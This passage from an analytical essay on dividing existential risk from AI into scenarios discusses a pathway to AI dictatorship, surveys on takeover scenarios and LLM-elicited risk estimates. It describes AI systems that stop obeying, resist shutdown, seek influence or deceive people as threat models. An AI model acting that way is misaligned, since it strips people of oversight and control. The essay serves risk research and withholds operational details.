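- *The system stops obeying.* Tests in which current models deceive people are relevant here, but they do not show what a system running a whole state would do.
- *The rulers cannot switch it off.* Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can have the legal authority and physical access to shut a system down and still be afraid to use them. If the system delivers the country's food, shutting it down could cause a famine unless there is a working substitute.
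- *The failures spread.* Researchers have shown in models of linked networks that damage to one can bring down another. Applying this to real farms and power grids requires evidence about how they depend on each other and what backups they have.
- *The survivors never rebuild.* A century without recovery would not prove this. Somebody would have to explain why recovery remained impossible.

The last argument is the hardest to make. Without it, even good evidence for the other four would show only that a terrible collapse is possible.

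A document with ten subclasses of five steps each would need fifty such arguments, or fewer if the subclasses shared some. One familiar heading can also cover several arguments. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a range of published accounts of how people might lose control of AI. Cotra argues that the most straightforward way of developing advanced AI would probably lead to loss of control unless developers took specific countermeasures. One of the four premises in Dung's argument is that rivalry and other collective action problems will lead people to build very powerful AI. That premise is about politics and economics, while evidence about training methods bears on Cotra's argument.

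The steps also depend on each other. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that might be correlated, and a model with ten quantities has forty-five. Most current risk models assume no correlation. If two steps each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of both is 1% if they are independent and 10% if they always happen together. Jackson and colleagues warn that when data are scarce, a very detailed model can give a false sense of accuracy. A simpler model may be more reliable even though it leaves more out.

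### Scenarios that nobody has described

A list of subclasses can include only the scenarios that somebody has thought of. In August 2020, the researchers Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 people working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among five scenarios and a sixth option for anything else. The researchers published the results in 2021.

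In the first scenario, one hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. In the second, many AI systems learn to seek influence and then fail catastrophically. In the third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about. The fourth is a war made worse by AI, and the fifth is deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war.

Respondents' median probability for each of the five well-known scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20%, and most of the alternatives respondents described had never appeared in public. If the respondents were right, a document that covered only those five would have missed a substantial part of the risk.

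Respondents disagreed strongly, even though the medians were similar. For each scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave at least three of the five scenarios a probability of 10% or less. Their median confidence in their own answers was only 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6. Many had changed their minds, and 69% had lowered their estimate for the single hostile AI since entering the field.

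The survey also acknowledges that its scenarios might overlap, even though several definitions include exclusions to keep them apart. The AI dictatorship could count as misuse, because a government started it, or as a case of AI pursuing the wrong goals.

These results are now historical evidence, since they predate ChatGPT and come from a small community. Newer surveys have included related questions but not this one. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, noted that data were still lacking on which scenarios experts found most plausible. The 111 AI experts in Field's own survey were divided over a premise that many scenarios share. About 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, while 37% agreed that future AI would be a tool without goals of its own. Someone in the second group could accept the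 first stage of the dictatorship story and reject the next.

In February 2026, 59 attendees of a meeting on existential risk answered questions about where their field should direct its resources. About 73% wanted more work on humans using AI to seize power, and opinion leaned slightly against more work on takeovers by misaligned AI. The answers reflect how neglected the attendees thought each scenario was as well as how likely, so they do not show which one the attendees thought most probable. The attendees were also a selected group, and before answering, some had read essays arguing for more attention to human takeovers.

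AI models agree with each other much more than people do, at least when they have to name one cause. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models which of Hendrycks and colleagues' four categories was the most likely primary cause of an existential catastrophe. The models named rogue AI in 88% of their answers and an AI race in 10%. Kauk told the models that the causes could interact but still required them to pick one.

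This format can exaggerate agreement. A model that gave rogue AI a 40% chance of being the main cause and each of the others 20% would name rogue AI, and so would a model that gave it 100%. Kauk also thinks the models' answers probably echo what people have written, so their agreement is weak evidence about which danger is greatest.

Describing the missing scenarios in more detail might itself be dangerous. A full account of the AI dictatorship would explain which forces to automate first, how to hide the plan from the army, and how to stop other countries from responding. This would help analysts judge whether the takeover could work, but it would also help anyone who wanted to attempt it. Sienicki and Sienicki deliberately leave out such operational details, so readers can't fully check the steps that matter most. Researchers could share the details privately with a few reviewers, but everyone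 else would have to trust them.

### Four conventions and what they cost

The simplest convention is to leave existential risk undivided. The 2023 survey of AI researchers came close to this because it covered extinction and permanent disempowerment in a single question, so each catastrophe counts once, however many classes it might belong to. The wording is also easy to reuse. Kauk put the same question to the AI models and could compare their answers directly with the researchers'. The middle 90% of models gave estimates from 3.5% to 15.8%, while the middle 90% of researchers ranged from 0% to 70%.

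A single figure for existential risk leaves out how the catastrophe would happen. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism". Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies that it is important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned about existential risk. Both have a point, because the total is worth knowing, but a government cannot use it to decide whether to guard against coups or against disobedient machines.

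An undivided question can also hide differences in how people interpret it. The attendees surveyed in February 2026 gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Some said they would not count a future in which human values still had a major influence, even if AI made the decisions, but others might have counted it.

A second convention is to divide scenarios along one axis and state which one. Grey and Segerie divide them by cause and acknowledge that other divisions are possible. This suits a textbook, but each chapter then covers only part of a scenario that may span all of them. A reader who looked up the AI dictatorship under misuse might never learn that the rulers could lose control of their own system.

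According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, researchers for the MIT AI Risk Repository brought together 74 frameworks and could fit most of the 1,725 risks they found into 24 classes. The repository puts each risk in the single class that fits it best. This prevents double counting, but a risk can still fit more than one class. An AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon could belong in the class for weapons and cyberattacks or the one for dangerous capabilities. If the repository filed the AI dictatorship under the centralization of power, someone searching for AI that pursues its own goals would not find it.

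Analysts can also model pathways that share steps. For example, the AI dictatorship and a takeover by a rogue AI would be separate pathways that both include a failed shutdown. The dictatorship would also share its last step, the failure to rebuild, with a nuclear war that didn't involve AI. An independent backup system that halved the chance of a failed shutdown would halve the probability of every pathway that requires one, so analysts can use the model to find where a single safeguard would do the most good.

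This convention is the most informative, but it also takes the most work. Jackson and colleagues suggest that research groups could build such models from common parts, as cybersecurity analysts do with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the steps attackers take. Nothing similar exists for loss of control. The researchers also expect the field to need several models with different assumptions. Even if two models give different estimates of a risk, the same safeguard might reduce it most in both, which could be enough for a decision. Any list of pathways will be incomplete, however, so their combined probability is better read as a minimum than as the total.

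### When to leave the category undivided

An undivided category is better for comparing existential risk with other risks. The AI dictatorship belongs at the top of a severity scale if humanity would never recover from it, whether it was mainly a case of misuse or misalignment. An undivided category is also better for a short public statement, or for a survey meant to estimate the total risk, where more subclasses would probably raise people's estimates without making them more accurate.

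Dividing the category is useful when its parts call for different actions, and the division can be limited to what the decision requires. A government choosing between limits on automated armies and research on controlling AI needs scenarios divided by cause. A government deciding whether to store seeds and tools needs to know how likely a collapse with survivors is, so it could simply separate futures with survivors who could use the supplies from futures without them.

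Researchers could first ask survey respondents for the total probability of existential catastrophe, then ask them to divide that total among a few mutually exclusive classes, including one for scenarios nobody has described. An expert who began with 8% would still have 8% at the end, however many classes the researchers listed. But the wording of the list could influence how the expert divided the 8%, so the researchers should give different groups different classes and check whether the shares change.
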